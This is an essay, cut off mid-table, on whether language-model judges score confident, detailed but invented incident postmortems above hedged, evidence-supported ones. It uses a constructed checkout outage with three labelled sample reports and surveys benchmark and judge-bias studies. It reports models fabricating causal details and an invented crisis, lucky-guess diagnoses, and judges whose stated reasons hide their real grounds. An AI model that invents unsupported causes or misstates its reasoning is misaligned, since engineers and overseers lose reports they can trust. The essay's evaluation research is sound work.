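# Do model judges prefer confident, specific incident stories to evidence-supported ones?

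## Incident postmortems, known faults and model judges

Language models now write postmortems of computer outages, and other language models grade them. Do the graders give higher marks to a confident, specific story than to a plainer account that the evidence supports?

### What a postmortem contains

A postmortem is a written account of what happened in an incident, when and why. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from Google's book on running large systems, lists the usual contents: the incident, its impact, the actions engineers took to contain it, the root cause or causes, and follow-up actions to keep it from happening again. Senior engineers at Google review the first draft before it circulates, checking, among other things, whether the team collected the key incident data and whether the root cause was "sufficiently deep". A language model that grades postmortems does some of this checking.

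A postmortem explains an incident as a chain of causal links, some of which can be right and others wrong. Google's *Example Postmortem* covers a 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service. A newly discovered sonnet used a word that had never appeared in Shakespeare's works, and users searched for that word. Those searches failed and leaked resources, and under exceptionally high load the leak led to a cascading failure.

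Models that write incident accounts are given much the same assignment. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) gives a model a synthetic log file averaging 56,000 entries and asks for the structure of the system, a phase-by-phase account of its behaviour, and a diagnosis with root cause, causal chain, evidence and level of confidence. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 postmortems from a single personal-assistant system. Anthropic's model Claude co-wrote them under Wu's protocol, which requires a full causal chain and a timeline precise to the minute "where logs allow". That proviso matters because a model can give an exact minute even when no log contains it.

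Wu's system also gave a user a fluent industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. A logging bug had put an error page into a cache, and a model later in the pipeline wrote the analysis from that page. This was ordinary assistant output, not a postmortem, but whoever writes a postmortem works from similar fragments.

### Telemetry and injected faults

The evidence for a postmortem is mostly telemetry, which OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines as data emitted from a system and its behaviour. Metrics are numbers over time, such as processor use or response time. Logs are the messages that each component writes as it runs. Traces follow a request from one component to the next and record how long each step took.

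Failures spread between components, which makes telemetry hard to interpret. If a payment service relies on a database and the database stalls, the alarms may well go off in the payment service. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a root cause by the component where the failure started, the time it started and the reason. After an unplanned outage, engineers have to infer all three from what the system happened to record, and they can get them wrong.

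Fault injection avoids this problem because researchers break a test system on purpose, so they know the cause before they look at any telemetry. In *RCAEval*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran three demonstration applications of 12 to 64 services each, sent them 10 to 200 requests per second and recorded their normal behaviour. They then injected a fault into a randomly chosen service and recorded what followed. Some faults overloaded the processor or leaked memory, others delayed or dropped network packets, and others were bugs that the researchers wrote into the source code. The resulting dataset has 735 failure cases, each labelled with the faulty service and the metric or log that reveals the fault.

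An injected fault does not always cause the intended failure, because Kubernetes, the software on which many companies run their services, can recover from the damage and hide it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore restore a clean system before every attempt, confirm that it works, and then inject the fault. They accept the case only if the faulty condition is active at its target, the expected local failure is present, and any symptom they specified further up has appeared. They rejected 46 of 800 planned faults. They keep the verified plans for the other 754 and hide them from the model under test. Each verified plan is a fault record, which establishes with certainty what the researchers broke, where and when.

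A fault record identifies the fault that started an incident, but not the steps that led from it to the symptom. For example, a record that somebody disabled a database at noon does not show how this caused customers to see errors. To identify those steps, annotators for Cloud-OpsBench went through the captured logs, settings and alerts of each case and marked the facts that connect the symptom to the fault.

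### A constructed incident and three reports

The following incident is constructed, and so are the reports on it. An online shop has a checkout service and a payments service. Checkout keeps a pool of open database connections. Each request borrows a connection and gives it back, and when none is free the request waits. As a test, an engineer changes the size of the pool. The telemetry afterwards contains this:

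- At 14:02 a configuration change cuts the pool from 100 connections to 10.
- At 14:03 waits for a connection rise.
- At 14:04 checkout latency, the time a request takes, goes from 200 ms to 4 s.
- Payments stay normal throughout.
- No garbage-collection logs exist. (Garbage collection is the housekeeping by which a program frees memory, and it can pause the program while it runs.)

The fault record has one entry: the engineer cut the pool from 100 to 10 at 14:02. Report A is plain and hedged.

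> Checkout slowed from 200 ms to 4 s per request at about 14:04. Payments stayed normal. A configuration change at about 14:02 had cut the database connection pool from 100 to 10, and waits for a connection rose at 14:03. The smaller pool probably caused the delay, but we have not yet confirmed this by restoring the old setting.

Report B is vivid and false.

> At 14:01:37 a 4.2-second garbage-collection pause froze the payments service. Checkout requests timed out and retried at the same time, and the retries spread through the shop until they had used up every database connection. By 14:04 checkout latency had risen to 4 s. The root cause is the garbage-collection pause in payments.

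Report C names the true cause and makes up the steps between.

> At 14:02 a configuration change cut the database connection pool from 100 to 10. The shortage deadlocked the orders table at 14:02:41 and forced the database to switch to its standby copy. The standby's empty cache raised checkout latency to 4 s at 14:04.

Reports B and C state their claims as certain, without hedges such as "probably", and give many specific details (exact times, quantities, component names and mechanisms). Report A is also specific, but all of its details come from the telemetry. In Report B, the 4 s at 14:04 is correct, so a reader who spot-checked that number would be reassured. However, the payments metrics contradict the freeze, and there are no garbage-collection logs that the 4.2 seconds could have come from. The unsupported claims in Report C are harder to catch because its first and last facts match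 the telemetry, and only the deadlock, the standby and the empty cache have no evidence behind them.

### Truth and support

A causal link is true if the incident happened that way, and supported if the available telemetry provides evidence for it. A link is invented if the writer states it as fact with no evidence for it in the telemetry, even if it later turns out to be true.

These properties apply to individual links, and a long postmortem may contain every combination of them. To classify a whole report, we only need to check whether the root cause is true and whether the telemetry supports the links from it to the symptom.

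| | Telemetry bears out the links | Telemetry does not bear out the links |
|---|---|---|
| **Root cause true** | Report A | Report C |
| **Root cause false** | None of the three: a reasonable mistake on misleading evidence | Report B |

A report can also be supported by the available evidence and still be wrong. If an update to the checkout software had also gone live at 14:02, and the record of configuration changes had been lost, a careful engineer would have had some justification for blaming the update, but would have been wrong. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) plant false leads of this sort in *DataTrace*, a benchmark on faults in data pipelines. One example is an issue tracker entry that blames the wrong query.

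Support also comes in degrees. In Report A, the events happen in the right order and the rising waits link the cause to the symptom. This is decent evidence but not proof. The evidence would be much stronger if latency fell after the old pool size was restored. The "probably" in Report A is accurate, so a grader that marks it down as weak writing misjudges the evidence.

Kwok and colleagues show with an example why a correct answer is not enough. A dashboard reports daily revenue as $124 million instead of $127 million because the pipeline used the previous day's exchange rates. Two solvers both identify the exchange-rate table as the cause. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced the dependencies between them, while the other read only the dashboard figure and a build log, and guessed. Grading the answer alone would give both solvers the same score.

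A lucky guess is a correct root cause from a solver that has not inspected enough evidence to establish it. In DataTrace, "enough" means at least half of the objects on an accepted evidence path. Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues use a stricter standard that requires a complete chain of evidence. On their two test applications, GPT-5 named the right cause without completing the chain in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. These figures can't be compared directly with DataTrace's 18%, because they are shares of all cases and the 18% is a share of correct answers only.

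Both benchmarks measure what a model looked at during its investigation, but a postmortem's reader has only what the model wrote. A model could open every relevant log, establish the cause properly and still write Report C, because the written explanation need not stick to what the model found. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure shows that a solver opened the right objects, but not that its answer depended on them.

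### How a judge scores, and from what material

A judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the method, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out that these two formats can give conflicting results. A judge may score one text 5 and another 4, then pick the second when it compares them directly. It can also pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. An effect measured with single scores may therefore be smaller or larger when the judge compares pairs.

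In either format the judge may also work from a rubric, a list of criteria to apply in turn. Li and colleagues find that rubrics commonly cover linguistic quality, such as fluency and coherence, as well as accuracy of content. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses a judge to assess reports on AI agents' failures, with a rubric covering detection, mechanism, specificity, actionability and evidence. The judge also compares reports in pairs, and it sees each pair twice with the order swapped because position alone can affect the verdict. For these comparisons, it is instructed to penalize unsupported claims.

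The paper leaves the rubric's evidence scores out of its tables because they were highly correlated with the mechanism scores. Reports that explain a mechanism well may also tend to cite good evidence, or the judge may be treating a well-told mechanism as evidence. The correlation fits both explanations, but they predict different evidence scores for a text like Report B.

What a judge can find out depends on the material it gets, and there are three situations.

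A model judge may see only its instructions and the report. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a paper on security teams' reports, the prompt for detailed grading contains the report, a checklist based on analysts' practice and a guideline for applying it. Li and colleagues warn that judging without a reference answer works poorly in domains where the judge lacks knowledge. A specific outage is an especially poor case for this kind of judging, because general knowledge of software might make a judge suspicious of Report B but isn't enough to establish whether payments froze at 14:01:37.

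A model judge may be given a correct reference answer to compare with the report, as in SLS-Bench. There, the judge receives the question, a reference summary of about 2,400 words and the model's report, and chooses one of five labels from "mismatch" to "strong match" on a rubric with seven dimensions. Iakovlev and colleagues convert the labels to numbers from 0 to 1 and average the verdicts of two judges. The strongest models score close to 1 for the overall diagnosis, but their scores for the timeline and for supporting claims with log evidence typically level off between 0.7 and 0.8.

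The judges in SLS-Bench never see the logs. Iakovlev and colleagues list this among their limitations, since the scores are only as good as the match between references and logs. The judges' ability to catch errors also depends on how much the reference contains. If the reference answer for the constructed incident were just "a configuration change cut the pool from 100 to 10", a judge could use it to fail Report B but not to fault Report C. If the reference gave the whole chain of events, the judge could notice that it includes no deadlock.

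Finally, the judge may see both the report and the telemetry. It could then check whether payments slowed down, whether any garbage-collection log exists and whether the database switched to a standby, but it may still skim or misread the data. DataTrace and Cloud-OpsBench avoid this problem by having software, rather than a judge, compare the evidence a model opened with the evidence the case requires.

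Two quantities, lift and reversal rate, make the opening question measurable. Lift is the rise in a judge's score caused by changing only a report's style. To measure it, one could rewrite Report A as dramatically as Report B, keeping its facts and degree of certainty, and compare the scores before and after. The reversal rate is the share of incidents in which a report with invented links outscores one with supported links, as when Report B or Report C beats Report A. A judge with considerable lift may still never reverse a pair if evidence affects its scores more than style does. Reversals can also occur with very little lift if the judge treats the invented details as true.

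## The view that judges reward the telling over the evidence

On this view, a model judge mostly grades the writing, so Report B can beat Report A by being the better story. Its supporters cite an argument about what information a judge has, and experiments on length, polish and plausibility.

### The no-access argument

The argument concerns a judge that receives only its instructions and the report.

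1. Such a judge can draw on the text in front of it and on what it learned in training.
2. Neither of these contains the telemetry of this particular incident.
3. So the judge can assess whether the report is coherent, fluent and plausible, but not whether the telemetry supports it.
4. A writer who invents causal links can make them coherent, fluent and plausible.
5. So a report's score need not track its support.

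*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the first half of this argument about model judges in general. If the decisive evidence is in neither the supplied text nor the judge's knowledge, the judge relies on its priors, meaning its expectations about what is usually true. This can hurt accurate reports as well as help invented ones, because a judge may penalize something valid that it has never come across. In Google's example postmortem, a newly discovered sonnet brought down a search service, which a judge could easily find less believable than a garbage-collection pause.

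Step 4 also gives an advantage to the writer who invents an explanation. Report B's writer could choose whichever mechanism best fitted the symptoms, while Report A's writer had to work with what the system recorded and admit that nobody had restored the old setting yet.

A judge that cannot check the evidence could still give higher scores to better-supported reports if careful investigators also tend to write better reports. It could also withhold a verdict or give every report a middling score. To conclude that it rewards the story, we need to know what judges do when they lack the facts.

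*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests this with claims about invented people, about whom no model can know anything. Without a news report in the prompt, the four judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the lies when given one report and 71% when given three reprints of it. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. The judges accepted lies and truths at nearly the same rates, as the no-access argument predicts.

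*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports evidence against this view. The researchers gave a judge with 9 billion parameters passages written for other claims instead of the relevant evidence. It reached a verdict on only 43 of 300 claims, and in 32 of those it labeled the claim refuted. So a judge without relevant evidence doesn't always accept a claim. But this judge could leave a claim undecided, which is usually not an option for a judge scoring a postmortem.

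### Early tests of length and polish

The best-known experiments are about verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to prefer the longer answer regardless of what it adds. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list before the original, so an answer with five points now had ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges correctly declared a tie when two answers were identical, so they weren't choosing at random.

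In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how judges weigh length and polish against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. They checked the answers by hand and corrected those that did not fit their intended kind. Judges then compared every pair of answers to each question in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons.

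Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. These are some of the ratings from the two model judges:

| Kind of answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1206 | 1182 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 |
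| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors but poor grammar, about 100 words | 771 | 904 |

Both judges rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. For GPT-4 the gap was 110 points, which implies roughly a 65% chance of preferring the flawed answer. Both also rated answers with major factual errors in good English above correct answers in bad English. The "minor" errors were mostly fabricated names and wrong numbers, similar to the invented details in a postmortem. For example, one answer about stress recommends meditation with a professional called John Zen.

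However, these judges did reward accuracy. Both ranked the full-length correct answer first, and the short correct answer ranked above the long one with major errors. The ratings suggest that GPT-4 and Claude-1 weighed length and polish against accuracy to a degree that most people who run computer systems would find alarming. GPT-4 sometimes identified major errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short correct one.

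Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to measure this trade-off more directly. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. They told the judge to give an overall preference and to rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations alone are weak evidence that judges put style ahead of correctness, because a model that writes better answers may also get more facts right.

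In their second experiment, the researchers changed one model's answers and measured how much its score fell. Changing one salient fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Having GPT-4o-mini compress the answers as much as possible, with instructions not to change the factual claims, lowered it by 63%. (A sarcastic rewrite lowered it by 96%, but tone is a separate matter.) Comparing the factual change with the compression is not quite fair, because one wrong fact affects a small part of a long answer, whereas the compression affected every sentence and may have removed useful explanation.

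### The length preference in later judges

Length is easy to measure, so researchers can correct for it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Before this correction, the benchmark was very easy to manipulate through answer length. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

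To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(M + \phi \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + I\right)$$

*M* is the difference between the two models, and *I* is how hard the instruction is. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the typical size of such differences, and φ is how strongly the judge reacts to length. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. The baseline model's range of win rates shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, rose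 from 0.94 to 0.98.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both long and short answers from every model, and may give bad estimates for a model whose answers are always long. The correction also treats human votes as the standard to match, although Dubois and colleagues concede that voters may focus on surface features instead of factual accuracy. If Report A and Report B were equally long, the correction would not help Report A.

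Newer judges mostly show little bias toward longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on the questions that Zheng and colleagues had used, although the paper warns against generalizing from one rubric and one measure of length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found more variation. Three judges, including a Llama model, preferred answers with added filler, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter version. All of them usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete.

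Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested padding on current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted the verdicts that padding changed, beyond those that change anyway when a judge sees the same prompt twice. Padding the worse answer changed 16 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but no more than 3 in 100 for any of the five judges from 2026. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 in 100 for the 2026 judges, so these models now mark down filler. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, which may have helped. Even so, anyone who supports this view by saying that judges prefer long answers is relying on results from older models.

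### Informative answers and plausible explanations

A judge that penalizes filler can still reward an invented postmortem, because the postmortem isn't padded. Report B gives a cause, a duration and a mechanism, which would all be valuable if they were true.

The closest evidence comes from judges of answers to questions about images. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) call an answer informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In one case, the question was the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it recognized that the name wasn't visible.

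To measure this, Zou and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with their accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 percentage points lower on the second group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower. With answers of equal length, the gaps were still 44.6 and 33.7 points. The second group could be harder to judge, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is much larger than the effects of padding, and the park question resembles the choice between a report that says "not yet confirmed" and one that supplies an answer.

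In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the explanation. Their 14 judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and 29.7% when given an ordinary, plausible one. Judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" once an explanation was added.

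Generic explanations with no specific content instead made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and explanations taken from a different question made them much more likely to. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked about as well as plain justifications. So the judges seem to have responded to a relevant, coherent reason for the answer, and hardly at all to rhetoric. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when given explanations.

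The explanations also made judges accept more correct answers. Cai and colleagues distinguish between a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and its general willingness to accept answers. On average, only the willingness clearly changed. If two postmortems each have a plausible explanation, both scores may rise and their order may stay the same. The order is more likely to change when only one has a full story, for example because the engineer who wrote the other honestly says the cause is still unknown.

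### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is training on human preferences. If people choose longer and more detailed answers, a model trained on their choices might learn to do the same when it acts as a judge. The human judges in Wu and Aji's experiment did favour longer answers, and AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because they had found similar preferences in people. But these are only parallels, and none of these studies tests the cause by training the same judge with and without preference data. Lukassen and colleagues note that they can't trace differences between models to training data because the data are not public. The proposed cause is still conjecture, and it doesn't obviously explain why newer judges mark down padding.

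Judges may also use fluency as a stand-in for quality, which researchers have partly tested. When Wu and Aji had GPT-4 rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, its evaluations improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy. This suggests that good writing had been making up for factual errors when GPT-4 gave a single score.

Judges following their instructions could explain some of the effect. Wu and Aji's prompt for the single score included "level of detail". Zou and colleagues observe that common judging prompts list accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and that a judge can assess all of these except accuracy without looking at the evidence. A judge that gives each criterion equal weight would favour a detailed invented story even if it had no hidden bias.

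Asking about accuracy separately is not always enough, though. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges read explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were barely better than chance at identifying the faithful explanations. The same prompt asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. On this more concrete question, two of the three judges were very good at telling explanations whose advice worked from the rest.

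The last proposed cause is that a judge decides on a verdict first and then writes reasons for it, so writing an explanation doesn't constrain the score. There is good evidence that a judge's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes judges that make consistent decisions for reasons they don't acknowledge. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side 27 times, and in 18 of these cases it had listed evidence for the other side. But judges sometimes do state their real reasons. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports judges that openly favoured answers for their citations, even when the citations were fake.

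Judges can evidently be biased without rationalizing, so none of this shows that after-the-fact reasoning causes the preference for a good story. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer without writing an explanation, and all eight were biased in at least three of the twelve tests.

### General questions and private facts

This view is weak because its argument and most of its evidence concern different situations. The no-access argument is about facts that a judge cannot know, such as whether a payments service froze at 14:01:37. Most of the experiments use general questions, about coping with stress or the price of a pen, whose answers the judge may already know. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems it could solve by itself. A judge that fails in this way isn't using knowledge it has, which is a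 different fault from lacking that knowledge.

Judges might do even worse on incidents because they have no knowledge to fall back on, and Cai and colleagues' results give this some support. On easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. On the main set, where the judges' own accuracy was only 52%, rejection fell from 42% to 30%. But the two sets also differ in how the wrong answers arose. GPT-5.4 mini gave wrong answers to the easy questions because the researchers told it to, whereas its wrong answers in the main set were genuine mistakes. A judge that detects that it lacks the relevant knowledge might also become more cautious, as the fact-checking judge did.

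The general questions also make errors easier to spot. In one test by Lukassen and colleagues, the better answer keeps its correct conclusion but loses its valid reasoning, and the 2026 judges missed only 2 to 10% of these flaws. One flawed answer says the price of a magazine depends on "quantum shopping" and the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. Databases do deadlock, however, so a judge that sees only Report C can't tell that the deadlock it describes didn't happen.

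## The view that detail and assurance are fair signs of quality

A judge that can't check whether a deadlock happened may still be right to give a report some credit for describing one. On this view, authors who investigated an incident usually have more details to report than authors who didn't, and better reasons to sound sure. Rewarding detail and assurance is then a sensible shortcut, even if it sometimes gives a high score to an invented account such as Report B.

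### What exact details are for

Engineers have practical uses for exact details. Under Wu's protocol, the writer gives a precise timeline and explains why the failure happened when it did and not earlier, which requires working out when several conditions, each harmless by itself, first occurred together. Wu also argues that a report on an AI agent's failure must record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Across the 22 incidents, that period ranged from 13 hours to 60 days, a difference that would be lost if a postmortem said only that "the problem went unnoticed for some time".

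Specific claims are also easier to check. An engineer can look up the payments metrics for 14:01 and see that Report B's freeze never happened. A one-sentence postmortem such as "Database trouble briefly affected some customers" is true of the constructed incident and of countless others, and hardly any telemetry could refute it. A judge that took off points for errors and gave none for detail would reward this evasion, scoring the sentence at least as high as Report A, whose author risked being wrong with every number.

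A similar argument applies to assurance. If an engineer restores the old pool size and latency falls, "the smaller pool caused the delay" is a better sentence than "the smaller pool may have contributed". A judge that always preferred the hedge would penalize the engineer for confirming the cause.

These are good reasons to want correct details and justified certainty. However, making a claim easy to check only helps if somebody checks it. A judge that sees only the report has to treat the mere presence of detail as a sign of quality, which requires some reason to believe that more detailed reports are better.

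### Agreement with human readers

One possible reason for this view is that model judges mostly agree with people. Zheng and colleagues compared model judges with 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person's choice 85% of the time on the opening questions, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgment, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

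A model judge's preference for detailed answers may match readers' preferences, but Zheng and colleagues measured preference, and people can prefer something false. Two readers without access to the logs might both find Report B more informative than Report A, but their agreement wouldn't show that the freeze happened. The 75% figure is also ambiguous, since GPT-4 may have identified things that people missed, or its explanations may have persuaded them.

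The average also includes many easy comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. Choosing between two competently written postmortems is probably more like comparing closely matched chatbots.

### Detail as evidence of an investigation

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows when an unchecked detail is a sign of quality. Let *I* mean that the author investigated the incident properly, and *T* that the report gives exact times. Then:

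$$P(I \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(T \mid I)\,P(I) + P(T \mid \text{not } I)\,P(\text{not } I)}$$

Suppose that 50 of 100 authors investigated, and that 40 of them (80%) give exact times in their reports, as do 10 of the other 50 (20%). Investigators then wrote 40 of the 50 reports with exact times, so exact times should raise a judge's confidence that the author investigated from 50% to 80%. Their absence should lower it to 20%.

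If a model writes the reports instead, and gives exact times in 90% of them whether or not it investigated, each half of the sample contributes 45 reports with exact times. The probability that a report with exact times came from an investigation then stays at 50%. The times look as precise as before, but they don't help a judge tell whether the model investigated.

The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. If investigators give exact times 90% of the time and other authors 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 60%. The result also depends on the share of authors who investigated. If only 20 of the 100 did, the original rates of 80% and 20% produce 16 reports with exact times from each group. A judge that sees exact times should then put the probability that the author investigated at only 50%, even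 though exact times are fairly strong evidence.

I made these rates easy to calculate with, so none of them is an estimate.

Still, one reason to expect a lower ratio for models than for people is that a language model can produce a plausible exact time as easily as a vague one. A human engineer usually gets a time like 14:01:37 from a log, and one who made it up would risk embarrassment if a colleague checked the log. Benchmarks such as DataTrace record what a model inspected, so researchers could measure the ratio by counting how often models give exact times after thorough and after poor investigations. A judge that learned from human postmortems might apply the human ratio to reports by models, although this is conjecture.

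Likewise, an assured tone is evidence for a claim only to the extent that authors sound more certain when they are right than when they are wrong.

### Longer explanations and lower probabilities

Detail also has a cost, because each added claim is another chance to be wrong. The conjunction rule states that two claims together can't be more probable than either of them alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

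Report C's explanation has three links between the connection shortage and the slow checkout. Suppose the first link is 80% likely, and each later link is 80% likely given the ones before it. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A reader who finds every step believable may be much more confident than that in the whole story.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule. In their best-known example, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

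Some of their other experiments are closer to postmortems, because the added detail is a cause. Students who were asked for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people gave an average estimate of 2.2%. Other students, asked about a California earthquake causing such a flood, gave an average of 3.1%. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, while another put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%. Each person saw only one version and so couldn't notice the contradiction, and a judge that scores one postmortem at a time also has no second version to compare.

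Adding a motive had a similar effect in a problem about a businessman under police investigation. The share of students who thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict rose from 23% to 50% when the killing was described as being "to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman found that suggesting a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind immediately. Report B's garbage-collection pause would meet all three conditions for many readers.

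Psychologists disagree about how much of this is faulty reasoning. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) mentions the proposal that people understand "probability" and "and" differently from the experimenters. Tversky and Kahneman considered one such misreading, of "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". To discourage it, they had new students rate each statement separately on a scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did.

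All of these experiments tested people, and the famous examples are a poor test of language models, which have probably seen the answers. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 answered an altered version of the Linda problem with the solution to the original. A model that solves the Linda problem could therefore still overrate an unfamiliar story such as Report C. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations make judges accept more wrong answers, which also suggests that models could overrate such stories, although the study did not test the conjunction rule.

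A longer postmortem can be more likely to be true than a shorter one if its author is more careful. This is consistent with the conjunction rule, which compares a claim with the same claim plus added detail, given the same evidence, whereas two postmortems may come from authors of very different quality. Suppose a careful author gives three causal links, each 95% likely given the ones before it, and a careless author gives a single link that is 60% likely. The careful author's explanation is 86% likely to be true, so it is both more informative and more probable. Extra links can reasonably raise a judge's confidence in a report, but only if they are strong enough evidence of a careful author to outweigh the added chances of error.

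### Detail in eyewitness testimony

People seem to infer an author's reliability from detail, and research on mock juries suggests that they can do it badly. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), people read a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, in which the two sides gave conflicting accounts. The relative detail of the two accounts affected which witnesses the readers believed and how much negligence they assigned to each party.

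In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes a later experiment by the same researchers in which students read a criminal case with two eyewitnesses. The prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit, and the defence witness said it was someone else. Depending on the version, the defence witness also said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness said that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of students who read the vague version voted guilty, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed version. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect.

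The students apparently took a good memory for snacks as a sign of a good memory for faces. By Bayes' rule, that inference works only if witnesses who identify the right person are more likely than other witnesses to remember such details. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly were worse at remembering peripheral details. If that holds generally, accurate recall of the snacks should have made the students trust the witness less.

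Bell also reports that minor details did not significantly affect judgments of honesty in four studies from 1994. In the criminal case, minor details made a difference only when the other witness admitted to a gap in her memory. Report A includes a similar admission, that nobody has yet confirmed the cause, so it could be at a particular disadvantage in a direct comparison with Report B. These findings do not show whether model judges respond in the same way.

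### Debate and the lone advocate

The best experimental support for rewarding persuasive accounts comes from debates between models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions about science-fiction stories. The models arguing before the judges could read the stories, but the judges couldn't. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. The researchers also tested judges that saw only the question and the two answers.

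| Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
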